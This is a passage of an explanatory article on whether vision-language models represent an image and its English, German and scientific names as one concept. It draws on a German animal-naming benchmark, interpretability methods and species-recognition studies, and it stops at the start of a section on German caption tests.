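# Do multimodal models map an image and its names in different languages to one concept?

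## What it would mean for a concept to be shared

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. If a VLM is shown a photograph of a chaffinch and asked what species it is, at least three answers are correct: the English "chaffinch", the German "Buchfink" and the scientific name *Fringilla coelebs*, which is the same in every language. According to a popular account of these models, the photograph and the three names all lead to a single internal concept. Peinl and Tischler (2025) illustrated this account in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* with a diagram in which every input ends at one common vector (a long list of numbers). They also found that several open models often gave an animal's scientific name but missed its German one, which is hard to reconcile with the diagram, at least on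 a simple reading.

Species names suit the question well because they can have exact counterparts in other languages. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) uses the term "language neutrality" for the ideal of representing a concept the same way in every language, and notes that this ideal is problematic where words lack exact counterparts. English "rock", for example, can become "Felsen" (a rock formation) or "Stein" (a stone) in German. But "chaffinch" and "Buchfink" refer to the same birds, so if a model handles only one of these names, a difference in meaning cannot be the reason.

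### Two kinds of model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. Most VLMs add an image encoder and a projector to a language model. The image encoder divides an image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. The projector, often a small two-layer network, converts those vectors to the length that the language model uses. The language model then treats the patches as tokens alongside the text and generates its answer one token at a time. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, which it reduces by averaging to 256 visual tokens before the projection.

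Developers usually train the image encoder and the language model separately, then have to connect them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of one open model family did this. They first trained only the projector, which connects the two, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar data, keeping the encoder and language model frozen. Then they trained all three together on about a trillion tokens. The text accompanying the captioned web images was mostly Chinese and English. In a model like this, the link between a picture of a chaffinch and the German word "Buchfink" probably depends a good deal on what the language model learned from German text without pictures.

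A VLM's image encoder and language model can each have a concept without sharing it. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, after removing a few everyday concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from the captioned images. The image encoder could classify pictures of these things and the language model had the words for them, but the combined model named the missing concepts in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when the training captions had included them. This suggests that a VLM has to learn the link between picture and word largely one concept at a time.

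A few models have no separate image encoder. One is the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, described in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that this model's early and middle layers do the work of an encoder.

Image-text encoders, of which OpenAI's CLIP (2021) is the best known, work differently and don't generate text. One network turns a picture into a vector, and another turns text into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To identify the chaffinch, a user supplies a list of candidate names and takes the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. CLIP is therefore trained directly to place matching pictures and text close together, whereas a VLM is normally trained to predict the next token, and any closeness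 that arises inside its language model is a by-product. Many VLMs do borrow their image encoder from a CLIP-type model. The encoder in Qwen2.5-VL, for example, first went through CLIP-style training, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

### Measuring what happens inside

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The language model in Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers, so a token of the word "chaffinch" has 36 hidden states, as does a patch showing part of the bird's wing.

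To compare two hidden states, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A high value can be misleading. Suppose a sentence about chaffinches has the state (10, 1) and a sentence about tax returns has the state (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, even though the second coordinate, the only one that differs, has opposite signs. Subtracting the average of the two, (10, 0), from each lowers the similarity to −1.

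Something similar happens in real models. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared image descriptions across languages in two VLMs. Even mismatched descriptions had an average similarity of 0.65 in InternVL3.5-14B and 0.81 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Subtracting each language's centroid, which is the average state over many inputs in that language, reduced the similarity of mismatched pairs to almost zero. It also widened the gap between matched and mismatched pairs from 0.18 to 0.66 in the first model and from 0.09 to 0.69 in the second. A similarity of 0.8 between "chaffinch" and "Buchfink" therefore means little without knowing the similarity between "Buchfink" and an unrelated term such as "tax return".

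The logit lens turns a hidden state into words. At its last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix O, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and applies the softmax function to convert the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same step, softmax(O h), to a hidden state from an earlier layer. For example, if a model is about to write the German "Katze" and the lens gives "cat" the highest probability at an earlier layer, then "cat" is the reading at that layer. Each reading gives one token, so a name that spans several tokens, like *Fringilla coelebs*, takes several readings.

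The choice of layer matters a great deal when comparing an image with a word. In *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that text in other languages decoded into English words as early as layers 1 to 5 of a vision-language model, whereas image patches began to decode into the names of the objects they showed only beyond layer 20. A comparison at layer 10 would therefore be between text that already decodes into English and image patches that do not yet decode into object names.

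Activation patching tests whether a model uses an internal state, which cosine similarity and the logit lens don't show. The experimenter saves a state from a run on one input (the source), copies it into a run on another input (the target), and observes how the answer changes. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) used pictures of a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. In the source run, the model might be asked for the letter inside the heart, and in the target run, for the letter inside the star in a different picture. The researchers copied the hidden state of the colon before the answer.

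Copying the state at layers up to 20 left the answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. From layer 30 on, the target run gave the source's letter in at least 95% of cases, so by that depth the state held a finished answer. Between layers 23 and 29, the model gave the letter that the target picture had in the panel where the source picture had its heart. The state held a location, and the model then looked up the letter at that location in the target picture. The same procedure can show whether a state represents the concept of a bird or only a word for it.

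### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit version of the claim that pictures and words share a concept. Its name comes from the hub-and-spoke model of human semantic memory, which Karalyn Patterson and colleagues set out in 2007. In that model, the spokes are brain regions that each serve one sense, such as the visual and auditory cortices. The hub, in the anterior temporal lobe towards the front of each side of the brain, combines their input and stores its meaning. Wu and colleagues proposed that language models learn a similar arrangement during training. Early layers map the input into a common space, middle layers compute there, and the last layers turn the result back into words of the required language. A model could instead keep a separate region of its space for each language and each kind of input.

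The hypothesis does not require a sentence and its translation to have identical states. It does not even set a minimum similarity, because absolute values are hard to interpret in spaces with thousands of dimensions. What it requires is an ordering. Write h(x) for the hidden state at the end of an input x in one of the middle layers. Then

sim(h(sentence), h(translation)) > sim(h(sentence), h(unrelated sentence))

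where the unrelated sentence is in the same language as the translation. A picture and its caption can take the place of the sentence and its translation, and Wu and colleagues found the ordering in text, images and audio alike.

This is a modest requirement. "Buchfink" meets it if the model places it closer to "chaffinch" than to unrelated text. A model that placed all small songbirds at the same point would also meet it, so the inequality doesn't test whether a model can tell a chaffinch from a bullfinch.

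Wu and colleagues also claim that the language which dominates the training data anchors the shared space. Their example is a Chinese sentence that stops after the equivalent of "This paper is so hard to". In a model trained mostly on English, the middle-layer state should lie closer to the English token "write" than to the Chinese word for it, even though the model goes on to produce Chinese. The logit lens tests this directly by comparing the probabilities of the two tokens. This comparison usually can't be made for pictures, because the vocabulary contains no image tokens to compare with the English ones. The first claim can also hold without the second. BLOOM, a language model with a fairly balanced mix of training languages, placed translations near one another without any clearly dominant language in its middle layers. If both claims hold for an English-dominant VLM, a photograph of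 the bird should produce a state that roughly corresponds to "chaffinch", and the model should need a further step to reach "Buchfink".

The hub hypothesis concerns representations inside one model. The platonic representation hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) concerns different models and predicts that their representations converge as they improve. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this distinction, and evidence for one hypothesis is not automatically evidence for the other. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) used known pairs of pictures and words to fit a rotation between the spaces of separately trained vision and language models. On new concepts, the best model combinations placed a correct word among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059, about 64% of the time. That is far above chance, but it required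 the fitted rotation, whereas under the hub hypothesis, representations should be close without one. Gideoni and colleagues doubt that matches between separate models will ever be complete, because pictures and text carry different information; the caption "green", for example, doesn't specify the shade.

### Four senses of "shared"

Within a single model, "the same concept" can also mean several things, and experiments that seem to contradict each other have often tested different meanings.

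In the weakest sense, a concept is shared if the hidden states for the photograph, "chaffinch", "Buchfink" and *Fringilla coelebs* lie near one another, or at least nearer to one another than to the states for unrelated inputs. Wu and colleagues express this as an inequality. Sharing in this sense is a matter of degree because multilingual models keep language-specific information alongside the shared concepts, as *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) points out.

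A concept can also be shared if one internal feature responds to all its forms. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to break hidden states down into sums of a few directions, called features. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the states from these sums. A chaffinch feature would be active for the photograph and each of the three names, but inactive for a bullfinch. The states can be close together without such a feature, because they may share only a general feature for small birds. They can also be far apart even though they all contain the chaffinch feature, if their language-specific parts outweigh it.

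Interchangeability is a stricter requirement. It means that one state can replace another without changing the meaning of the answer. Suppose an experimenter copies a state from a run with the photograph into a run that contained the word "Buchfink". If the model still answers questions about a chaffinch in the language of the question, the two states are interchangeable. Gandikota and colleagues describe a mechanism that would allow this. In Qwen3-VL, certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) retrieve the same concept from a picture whether the question is in English or German, and later layers choose the word for it.

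Naming, the last of these, means that the model can get from the concept to its name in each language. Users notice whether a model can do this, and ordinary questions are enough to test it.

A model's representations of a concept in different languages can be close together even when the model fails to name the concept in one of them. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) gave text-only language models single words to translate and read the middle layers with the logit lens. Given a word meaning "cat", a model could reach the right concept in those layers, where it appeared as the word for "cat" in some high-resource language, but then fail to produce the word in a low-resource target language. *PolyFact* (2026) reports a similar case in Spanish, which is not a low-resource language. A model's later layers ranked "London" highly, but the model failed to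 produce "Londres".

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) compared how a text-only model handled a factual question in another language and a request to translate the answer. In both cases, the logit lens showed the same English answer in layers 21 to 25, but only the translation request moved the model towards the right foreign word. By this measure the two states held the same concept, but how the model got from the concept to the word still depended on the task.

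In VLMs, too, closely matched hidden states across languages do not ensure equally good answers. When Zheng and colleagues used a description's hidden state in one language to find its counterpart in another, the top match was correct about 98% of the time. Yet the models mentioned objects that were not in the picture much more often in some languages than in others, though this is not a test of naming.

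The chaffinch example is harder to interpret. Peinl and Tischler report that Llama 3.2 Vision, an open VLM from Meta, identified the photograph by its scientific name but did not produce "Buchfink" from the photograph, the Latin name or the English name. When given "Buchfink", it correctly returned *Fringilla coelebs*. They tested the model's answers and did not examine its hidden states. A model would give these answers if it mapped all four inputs to one vector but had no reliable way to get from there to the German word, or if it had no common vector and had memorised the step from German to Latin from text.

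## The German animal-name experiment

The chaffinch was one case in a much larger test, which Peinl and Tischler ran in December 2024 and January 2025 and published in April 2025. They showed pictures to open VLMs with 2 to 38 billion parameters and asked, in German and in English, what was in each picture. Developers train such models mainly on English, and some on Chinese, and Peinl and Tischler wanted to know why the German answers are weaker. A model can miss "Buchfink" because it doesn't recognise the bird, or because it recognises the bird but lacks the German word. Accuracy on German questions can't separate the two failures, so they varied the language of the prompt and the origin of the picture independently, and for animals they scored the scientific name as well as the common one.

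Newer models now outperform all the models tested, so the absolute scores matter less here than the differences between kinds of names.

### Pictures, prompts and judges

Peinl's public dataset, *FactSightVQA*, has 1,837 entries in six categories: 674 celebrities, 347 animals, 345 cars, 194 supermarket products, 185 plants and 92 sights. Of the animal pictures, 172 show species found in Germany and 175 show internationally known ones, though some animals in the German set, such as the wolf, also live elsewhere. Peinl and Tischler also included some less familiar entries to keep the dataset balanced.

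A jury of three language models decided whether each answer was right. For common names, Peinl and Tischler set a lenient standard because they had everyday users in mind. "Badger" counted as correct for a European badger. For insects, whose families can contain hundreds of species, a family-level name such as "longhorn beetle" or "mayfly" was enough. They rejected "duck", "butterfly" and "fish" as too coarse, and they admit that their cutoff was subjective.

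Each model has one score for scientific names under German prompts and another under English prompts. A scientific name leaves less room for lenient marking than a common name. *Fringilla coelebs* refers to a single species, so the scientific name was harder to get right unless the jury also accepted a bare genus like *Fringilla*. If models scored worse on common names despite the easier marking, stricter marking of common names would only have widened the gap.

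With about 170 pictures in each set, chance alone can move a score by roughly seven percentage points in either direction. Differences of 30 or 40 points are far outside that range, but several smaller differences in the results are not.

### Right in Latin, wrong in German

Four models showed the pattern most clearly: Qwen 2.5 VL from Alibaba, Llama 3.2 Vision from Meta, Pixtral from the French company Mistral, and InternVL 2.5 from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These are their scores on the 172 animals found in Germany, in percent:

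| Model | Scientific name, German prompt | German name, German prompt | Scientific name, English prompt | English name, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 71.3 | 25.8 | 70.9 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 60.7 | 28.1 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Pixtral 12B | 52.5 | 20.6 | 49.6 | 40.7 |
| InternVL 2.5 38B | 49.2 | 18.0 | 43.8 | 39.7 |

Under German prompts, Qwen gave the correct scientific name for 71.3% of the animals (about 123 of 172), which required it to tell the species apart in the pictures and understand a question in German. Its score was almost the same under English prompts, at 70.9%. Yet it gave the correct German name for only 25.8% of the animals (about 44). Its difficulty is with the German nouns rather than with everyday names in general, since it gave the correct English name for 56.8% of the animals under English prompts.

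These are averages, and they don't reveal which pictures went wrong. They do set a minimum, though. Write S for the share of pictures with a correct scientific name and G for the share with a correct German name. Even if every picture with a correct German name also had a correct scientific one, the share with the scientific name right and the German name wrong would be

S − G = 71.3% − 25.8% = 45.5%

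or about 78 pictures. If the two sets of correct answers overlap less than that, the share is larger. So Qwen failed to give the German name for at least 64% of the animals whose scientific name it knew (45.5 divided by 71.3). The corresponding minimum is 63% for InternVL, 61% for Pixtral and 54% for Llama.

One weakness of the inference is that it assumes the German question was equally clear in both cases. This is certainly true if a model gave both names in one answer. If it answered separate questions, it might have understood the request for a scientific name but misread the request for an everyday one. A general problem with German prompts is unlikely, because the models identified cars and supermarket products about equally well in either language. Unlike the name of a chaffinch, the names of cars and brands mostly stay the same across languages.

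The other weak point is the word "recognise". A model that has seen many photographs captioned *Fringilla coelebs* could learn to link the bird's appearance to those tokens without forming any state that "Buchfink" also connects to. Its score on scientific names would then measure a link between pictures and Latin. Qwen's training may have strengthened such links. When the Qwen team announced the model, they said they had greatly expanded the range of things it could recognise, including plants and animals, but didn't say which languages the labels were in. The English scores count somewhat against this reading. Llama did as well with English names (59.3%) as with scientific ones (59.1%), so its ability to identify the animals was not tied to Latin alone, though it could have learned the Latin and English names separately.

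### Animals known everywhere

On the 175 internationally known animals, the gap between scientific and German names was much smaller:

| Model | Scientific name, German prompt | German name, German prompt | Scientific name, English prompt | English name, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 52.0 | 39.0 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 50.1 | 39.2 | 50.3 | 66.7 |
| Pixtral 12B | 47.8 | 29.7 | 48.2 | 47.0 |
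| InternVL 2.5 38B | 35.8 | 25.7 | 34.9 | 44.6 |

Under German prompts it ranged from 10 points for InternVL to 18 for Pixtral, compared with 31 to 46 on the German set. All four models gave the German name more often for internationally known animals than for those that live in Germany, the reverse of what a German speaker might expect. The failure therefore depends on the species, because a model that could not produce German animal names would do equally badly on both sets.

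However, only part of the narrowing comes from better German. Qwen's gap shrank by 32.5 points, from 45.5 to 13.0, as its German names improved by 13 points and its scientific names got worse by 19. InternVL's scientific names also lost more than its German names gained. The two changes were about equal in Llama, and the improvement in German accounted for most of the narrowing only in Pixtral. The reason scientific names are harder for famous animals is unclear. Perhaps photographs of lions and elephants mostly appear online with their everyday names, whereas pictures of small European birds and insects often come from nature databases that label them in Latin.

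Comparing German names with English ones removes this complication, and the picture changes:

| Model | English minus German name, animals found in Germany | English minus German name, international animals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 31.0 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 31.2 | 27.5 |
| Pixtral 12B | 20.1 | 17.3 |
| InternVL 2.5 38B | 21.7 | 18.9 |

By this measure, only Qwen improved substantially on the international set. For the other three models, the gap between German and English shrank by three or four points, which could easily be due to chance. Llama named two thirds of the internationally known animals in English but fewer than two in five in German. Fame therefore makes animals easier to name in both languages, but for most of these models it does little to narrow the gap. The lenient marking may contribute to the high English scores here, since it accepted English names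 that were less exact than the scientific ones. That would also help explain why Llama scored 16 points higher on English names than on scientific names for the same pictures.

### Models that do not fit the pattern

Ovis 1.6, another open model from Alibaba, had almost no gap between scientific and German names. Peinl and Tischler tested two versions, built on the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter sizes of Google's language model Gemma 2. Under German prompts, the smaller one gave the right scientific name for 37.0% of the animals found in Germany and the right German name for 37.7%. The larger one scored 31.2% and 27.9%. The gap was small partly because Ovis was weak on scientific names, where even the smaller version scored barely half as high as Qwen, so it doesn't by itself show a better-shared concept. The smaller Ovis did have the best German score of any model on these animals,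 with about 65 correct names to Qwen's 44. It too did better in English, at 47.3%.

Google's PaliGemma 2 had the opposite profile. On the German set, it gave the correct German name for 15.9% of the animals and the correct English name for 25.6%, but the scientific name for only about 1%, or roughly two pictures. Its language model can hardly be the only reason, because the tested version uses Gemma 2 9B, the same language model as the smaller Ovis, which scored 37%.

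PaliGemma's later training is a more likely cause. Steiner, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma 2*, describe a family of base models meant for fine-tuning on particular tasks. For detailed captioning, they fine-tuned on DOCCI, which has 15,000 images with English descriptions averaging 136 words. Peinl and Tischler tested a version with this fine-tuning. Long English descriptions of everyday scenes probably contain few Latin species names, so the fine-tuning may have made the model less likely to produce names it had already learned. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the caption training caused the difference. But it does show that two VLMs can start from the same language model and end up using very different names for the same animals.

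More parameters did not reliably help. Across the whole benchmark, InternVL gained 6 points on average, and 14 at most, when Peinl and Tischler moved from the 8-billion-parameter version to the 38-billion one. Ovis did about 3 points worse with the larger language model. Steiner and colleagues had similarly found that the largest PaliGemma 2 often did little or no better than the middle-sized one. They suggested that this might be partly because Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 from scratch but trained the smaller ones by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The same difference might explain the Ovis result, though nobody has tested this.

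Good results on standard benchmarks did not predict good results here either, so a developer who relied on them would not have learned that a model lacked the German names of common birds. InternVL 2.5 38B and the larger Ovis had the best averages on the Open VLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, but were mediocre on Peinl and Tischler's questions. Llama 3.2 Vision had one of the lowest averages but was among the best at naming.

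### When the model does not recognise the picture

The models failed in another way on celebrities and sights. The best models recognised up to 93% of the international celebrities, but no model recognised more than 18% of the German ones. A person's name is usually the same in German and English, so a missing German noun can't explain the gap. The models had apparently not learned to connect these faces with their names in any language.

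The German sights were also harder than the international ones. Models that identified at least 95% of the international sights scored on average about 31 points lower on the German ones. Those below 83% scored about 54 points lower. Pixtral was an exception, with a gap of only about 20 points despite a middling overall score. Peinl and Tischler again attributed the failures to a lack of visual knowledge, because the models often didn't know what the picture showed.

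Familiarity with particular photographs could distort such comparisons, so Peinl and Tischler checked for it using pictures of celebrities. They compared pictures they had collected themselves with pictures from a public dataset that developers might have used in training. PaliGemma 2 recognised 63% of the celebrities in the public dataset and 38% in the new collection, which suggests that it had been trained on some of the public pictures. MiniCPM and Qwen also did better on the public dataset, by 10 and 5 points. The other models did better on the new pictures, by 18 to 28 points, so memorised photographs can't explain the results in general.

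Supermarket products were the easiest category, at around 94%. The name is usually printed on the packaging, so a model that can read it doesn't need to know the product. Cars were at around 75%. So animals and plants are the categories where the models often recognised the subject but failed to give its German name. Everyday names also differ most between languages in these two categories.

### The same names without pictures

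To find out whether the missing German names had anything to do with vision, Peinl and Tischler took a few species that a model had identified by scientific name but not by German name. They then asked the same model to translate the names, without showing it a picture. They reported five examples, four birds and a garden flower:

| Model | Correct German name | German name from the picture | German name from the scientific name | German name from the English name | Scientific name from the German name |
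|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Buchfink (chaffinch) | Goldammer | Trauerkehlchen | Gimpel | *Fringilla coelebs* (correct) |
| Llama | Stockente (mallard) | "Mallard" | Pfeifente | Maulwasserente | *Anas platyrhynchos* (correct) |
| Llama | Bartnelke (sweet william) | Düfte Gartendieb | Widderdistel | Schwedenkönigskraut | *Cornus sanguinea* (wrong) |
| Aria | Haubentaucher (great crested grebe) | Fischadler | Kolbenente | Gänsesäger | no answer |
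| Pixtral | Bachstelze (white wagtail) | Weißkehlchen | Weißmeise | Bachstelze (correct) | *Motacilla alba* (correct) |

Aria is an open model from Rhymes AI. None of the models could give an animal's German name from its scientific name. Only Pixtral could give the German name from the English one, and only for the wagtail. Three of the five answers were right when the models had to give the scientific name from the German one.

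The models' training text must therefore have included the German words, since Llama could not otherwise have returned *Fringilla coelebs* for "Buchfink". Llama could respond correctly when given the word but could not produce it as an answer. Text-only models also show this one-way failure, and later research offers several explanations for it. For sweet william and the grebe, however, the link between the German and scientific names seems to be missing in both directions, because Llama answered "Bartnelke" with the scientific name of the dogwood, a shrub, and Aria gave no answer for "Haubentaucher".

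In most of the bird examples, the model got the rough kind of bird right but the species wrong, either by naming a similar bird or by making up a plausible compound. The wrong answers "Goldammer" (yellowhammer) and "Gimpel" (bullfinch) name small songbirds like the chaffinch. For the mallard, Llama answered "Pfeifente" (wigeon), which is another duck. For the grebe, Aria suggested the osprey, the red-crested pochard and the goosander, which all live around water. Other answers aren't standard German names. "Maulwasserente" translates literally as "mouth-water duck", and "Düfte Gartendieb" as "scents garden thief". "Trauerkehlchen" has the same ending as "Rotkehlchen", the German for robin.

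Llama made another kind of error on the mallard picture. It answered "Mallard", which is the correct name in English, not German. Such answers lower the German score as much as naming the wrong bird does, but they point to a different weakness, because the model named the species and failed to switch to German. Without a count of these answers across all 172 animals, we can't tell how much of the German deficit they explain.

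### Whether pretraining is to blame

Peinl and Tischler then asked Llama 3.1 8B, the language model inside Llama 3.2 Vision, the same text-only questions and got the same answers. They concluded that the problem comes from the language model's pretraining, the long initial phase in which it learns from text, not from the later training on images.

The agreement between the two Llamas is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two models should by design give the same answers when there is no picture. According to Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the developers added an adapter, a set of extra layers through which the language model can draw on the output of the image encoder, instead of converting pictures into tokens for the language model to read like words. While training the adapter on pairs of images and text, they updated the encoder but left the language model's own parameters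 unchanged to preserve its abilities with text. *Llama Herd Expands*, a news report on the release, describes the new model as responding to text in the same way as Llama 3.1.

The check shows that Llama already could not turn *Fringilla coelebs* into "Buchfink" before it was trained on pictures, but it does not show that this is why Llama fails to produce "Buchfink" from a photograph. The adapter could also be at fault. Meta's documentation page *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* lists German among the supported languages for text, but only English for pictures combined with text. The adapter was trained on 6 billion image-text pairs, and if few of those were German, it had little training in linking pictures to German nouns, whatever the language model had learned. Gideoni and colleagues' experiment with pizza and umbrellas showed that a VLM can fail badly at naming something when both of its parts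 have learned it but the captions never connected them.

A comparison would be more informative in a model such as InternVL 2.5, whose developers changed the language model during training on images. According to *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), they first trained only the projector and later trained the full model, including the language model. If the original language model could translate *Fringilla coelebs* into German and InternVL could not, training on images would be the cause. If neither could, the evidence that pretraining is the cause would be stronger than it is with Llama. Peinl and Tischler report this check only for Llama, although Qwen had the widest gap, and none of their five examples comes from Qwen or InternVL.

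The choice of examples is a further problem. Peinl and Tischler looked only at five animals that the models had already failed to name in German from a picture. The models also failed to produce the German name from the scientific name in text for all five, which fits the explanation that a missing text link is the cause. If that explanation is right, the two routes should usually succeed or fail together across all the animals a model recognises. But the text route might also fail for many animals that the models name correctly from the picture, in which case the missing link would explain little. The five examples can't rule this out because they include no animals that the models named correctly from the picture.

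The wagtail example even suggests the opposite. Pixtral translated "white wagtail" into "Bachstelze" and matched "Bachstelze" to *Motacilla alba*, so it could both understand and produce the German word. Yet it answered "Weißkehlchen" when shown the photograph. Peinl and Tischler mention the correct translation when discussing the examples, but they conclude that the models could not give the German name from either the scientific or the English one.

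Some independent evidence supports their view that the language model matters. Steiner and colleagues compared the effects of a larger language model and higher image resolution, and found that multilingual tasks were among those that benefited mostly from the larger language model. That makes sense if the difficulty is in finding the words and not in seeing the picture. However, PaliGemma 2 and the smaller Ovis share a language model, and Ovis gave the correct German name more than twice as often (37.7% against 15.9%). Pretraining on text probably limits which German names a VLM can learn to use, but later training strongly affects which ones it produces. A weakness from pretraining is a reasonable explanation for Llama's result for the chaffinch, but the evidence is too thin to extend that explanation to the dozens of animals that Qwen could name in Latin and not in German.

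Peinl and Tischler also had no human baseline, and they note that even Germans might not know every animal in the dataset. This makes it hard to judge how poor a score of 25.8% is. The missing baseline doesn't affect the comparison between scientific and German names within one model, which is the more important result for the question of shared concepts. A person who grew up in Germany would probably show the reverse pattern, knowing the name "Buchfink" but not *Fringilla coelebs*.

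A larger set of text-only questions would show more about which names a model can produce, but not what its hidden states contain. When Llama answered "Goldammer" for the image of the chaffinch, its middle layers may have represented the exact species or little more than "small songbird".

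## Other tests that change only the language

The German result comes from one language pair and models that were current in January 2025. Later tests cover more languages and newer models, though few involve species names. Like the German experiment, they measure only the models' answers. Researchers keep the picture fixed, change the language of the name, caption or question, and count how often the model is still right.

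### Latin, English and Bengali names

In image-text encoders, the advantage of Latin can disappear or reverse. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on four sets of photographs. The candidate labels were phrases such as "a photo of *Lepus timidus*", one for each species in the set. The researchers ran the test once with scientific names and once with English ones ("mountain hare"). They also searched for the scientific names in LAION-400M, the collection of web images and captions that OpenCLIP learned from. These are the results for the larger of their two models:

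| Photographs | Species | Scientific names found in LAION-400M | Accuracy with scientific names (%) | Accuracy with English names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| semi-iNaturalist (all kinds of organisms) | 810 | 468 | 9.2 | 20.2 |
| semi-Aves (birds) | 200 | 173 | 11.1 | 59.0 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 190 | 6.9 | 76.3 |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 102 | 98 | 77.3 | 73.5 |

Parashar and colleagues attribute the low accuracy with scientific names to their absence from the training captions, where the names of 342 of the 810 species in the first set never occur. This can't be the whole explanation, because the captions include 190 of the 200 scientific names in CUB-200 and accuracy with those names was still only 7%. How often a name occurs next to a picture of the species probably matters more than whether it occurs at all. Flowers are the exception, perhaps because gardeners and nurseries often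 use Latin names in captions.

Like OpenCLIP, PaliGemma 2 did far worse in Latin than in English. The smaller Ovis did much better in Latin with the same language model and, according to Peinl and Tischler, the same image encoder, SigLIP-So400M. This strengthens the case that the later training on pictures and captions made the difference. So whether a model does better in Latin or in English seems to depend on which names accompanied the pictures, not on any general advantage of one kind of name.

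In a much larger test, VLMs again did better with Latin names, but the scoring makes this hard to interpret. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, showed 18 open models 100,000 pictures from ten groups of organisms, with prompts in English. On average, the models gave the correct scientific name for 12.3% of the pictures and the correct common name for 3.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 26.9% and 6.2%, far below its scores on Peinl and Tischler's animals. The species were more obscure, and an answer had to match the listed name exactly, whereas Peinl and Tischler's jury was lenient. The common-name field also contained Swedish, Danish and Norwegian names, which the researchers had to replace with English ones. BioCLIP 2, an image-text encoder that specialises in organisms, picks from a fixed list and so can't lose points over wording. It scored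 54.4% with scientific names and 50.0% with common ones, so strict matching may account for much of the gap in the other models.

When Rayeed and colleagues offered four common names to choose from, the average rose from 3.9% to 64.5%. They conclude that the models recognise names they cannot recall, which fits Llama's ability to understand "Buchfink" but not produce it. But they drew the three wrong options at random from the same biological class. For a chaffinch, these could be a duck, an owl and an ostrich, and a model that recognised only "small songbird" would choose correctly.

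Models often fail to link a species' common and scientific names, even in tests without pictures or German. *FishNet++* (Khan, Radwan and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL the names of 35,133 fish species and asked it to convert common names to scientific ones, and the reverse. It succeeded for 3.6% of the species in each direction. On the birds of CUB-200, it succeeded for 40.0%. Many of the fish are obscure, but the result suggests that models learn the equivalence of two names separately for each species, and that the gaps Peinl and Tischler found in five German examples are not limited to German.

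The later experiment most like the German one used photographs of seven kinds of freshwater fish from Bangladesh. In *IchthyoNoma*, Nazim-E-Alam, Rahman and Morol (2026) computed one vector for each of 10,321 photographs and then changed only the names. On their two collections of photographs, BioCLIP 2 was right 72% and 65% of the time with English names and 70% and 69% with scientific names. With Bengali names written in Latin letters, its accuracy fell to 36% and 38%. With names in Bengali script, its accuracy averaged over species was 14.2% and 14.3%, about the same as guessing among seven species (14.3%). Because the picture vectors didn't change, the failure is entirely on the text side.

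Jina CLIP v2, a multilingual encoder, did slightly better in Bengali script, at 21.9% and 16.4%, but it identified these fish poorly in every language. Replacing *Catla catla* with the synonym *Gibelion catla* raised BioCLIP 2's accuracy by 5 points on one collection, while using *Labeo catla* instead lowered it by 3. A difference of a few points between two languages could therefore come from the words chosen.

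### German captions in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the test of German animal names on models from late 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed. The best recent evidence on German comes from captions. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) uses 953 pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, with captions that differ only in the corresponding word. For example, a man feeds an elephant over a fence in one picture and a giraffe in the edited copy. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the captions into 13 languages, including German. A VLM gets credit for a pair only if it matches each picture to its caption and each caption to its picture, with the options in either order. That takes eight correct decisions, so a model that guessed would pass about 0.4% of the time.

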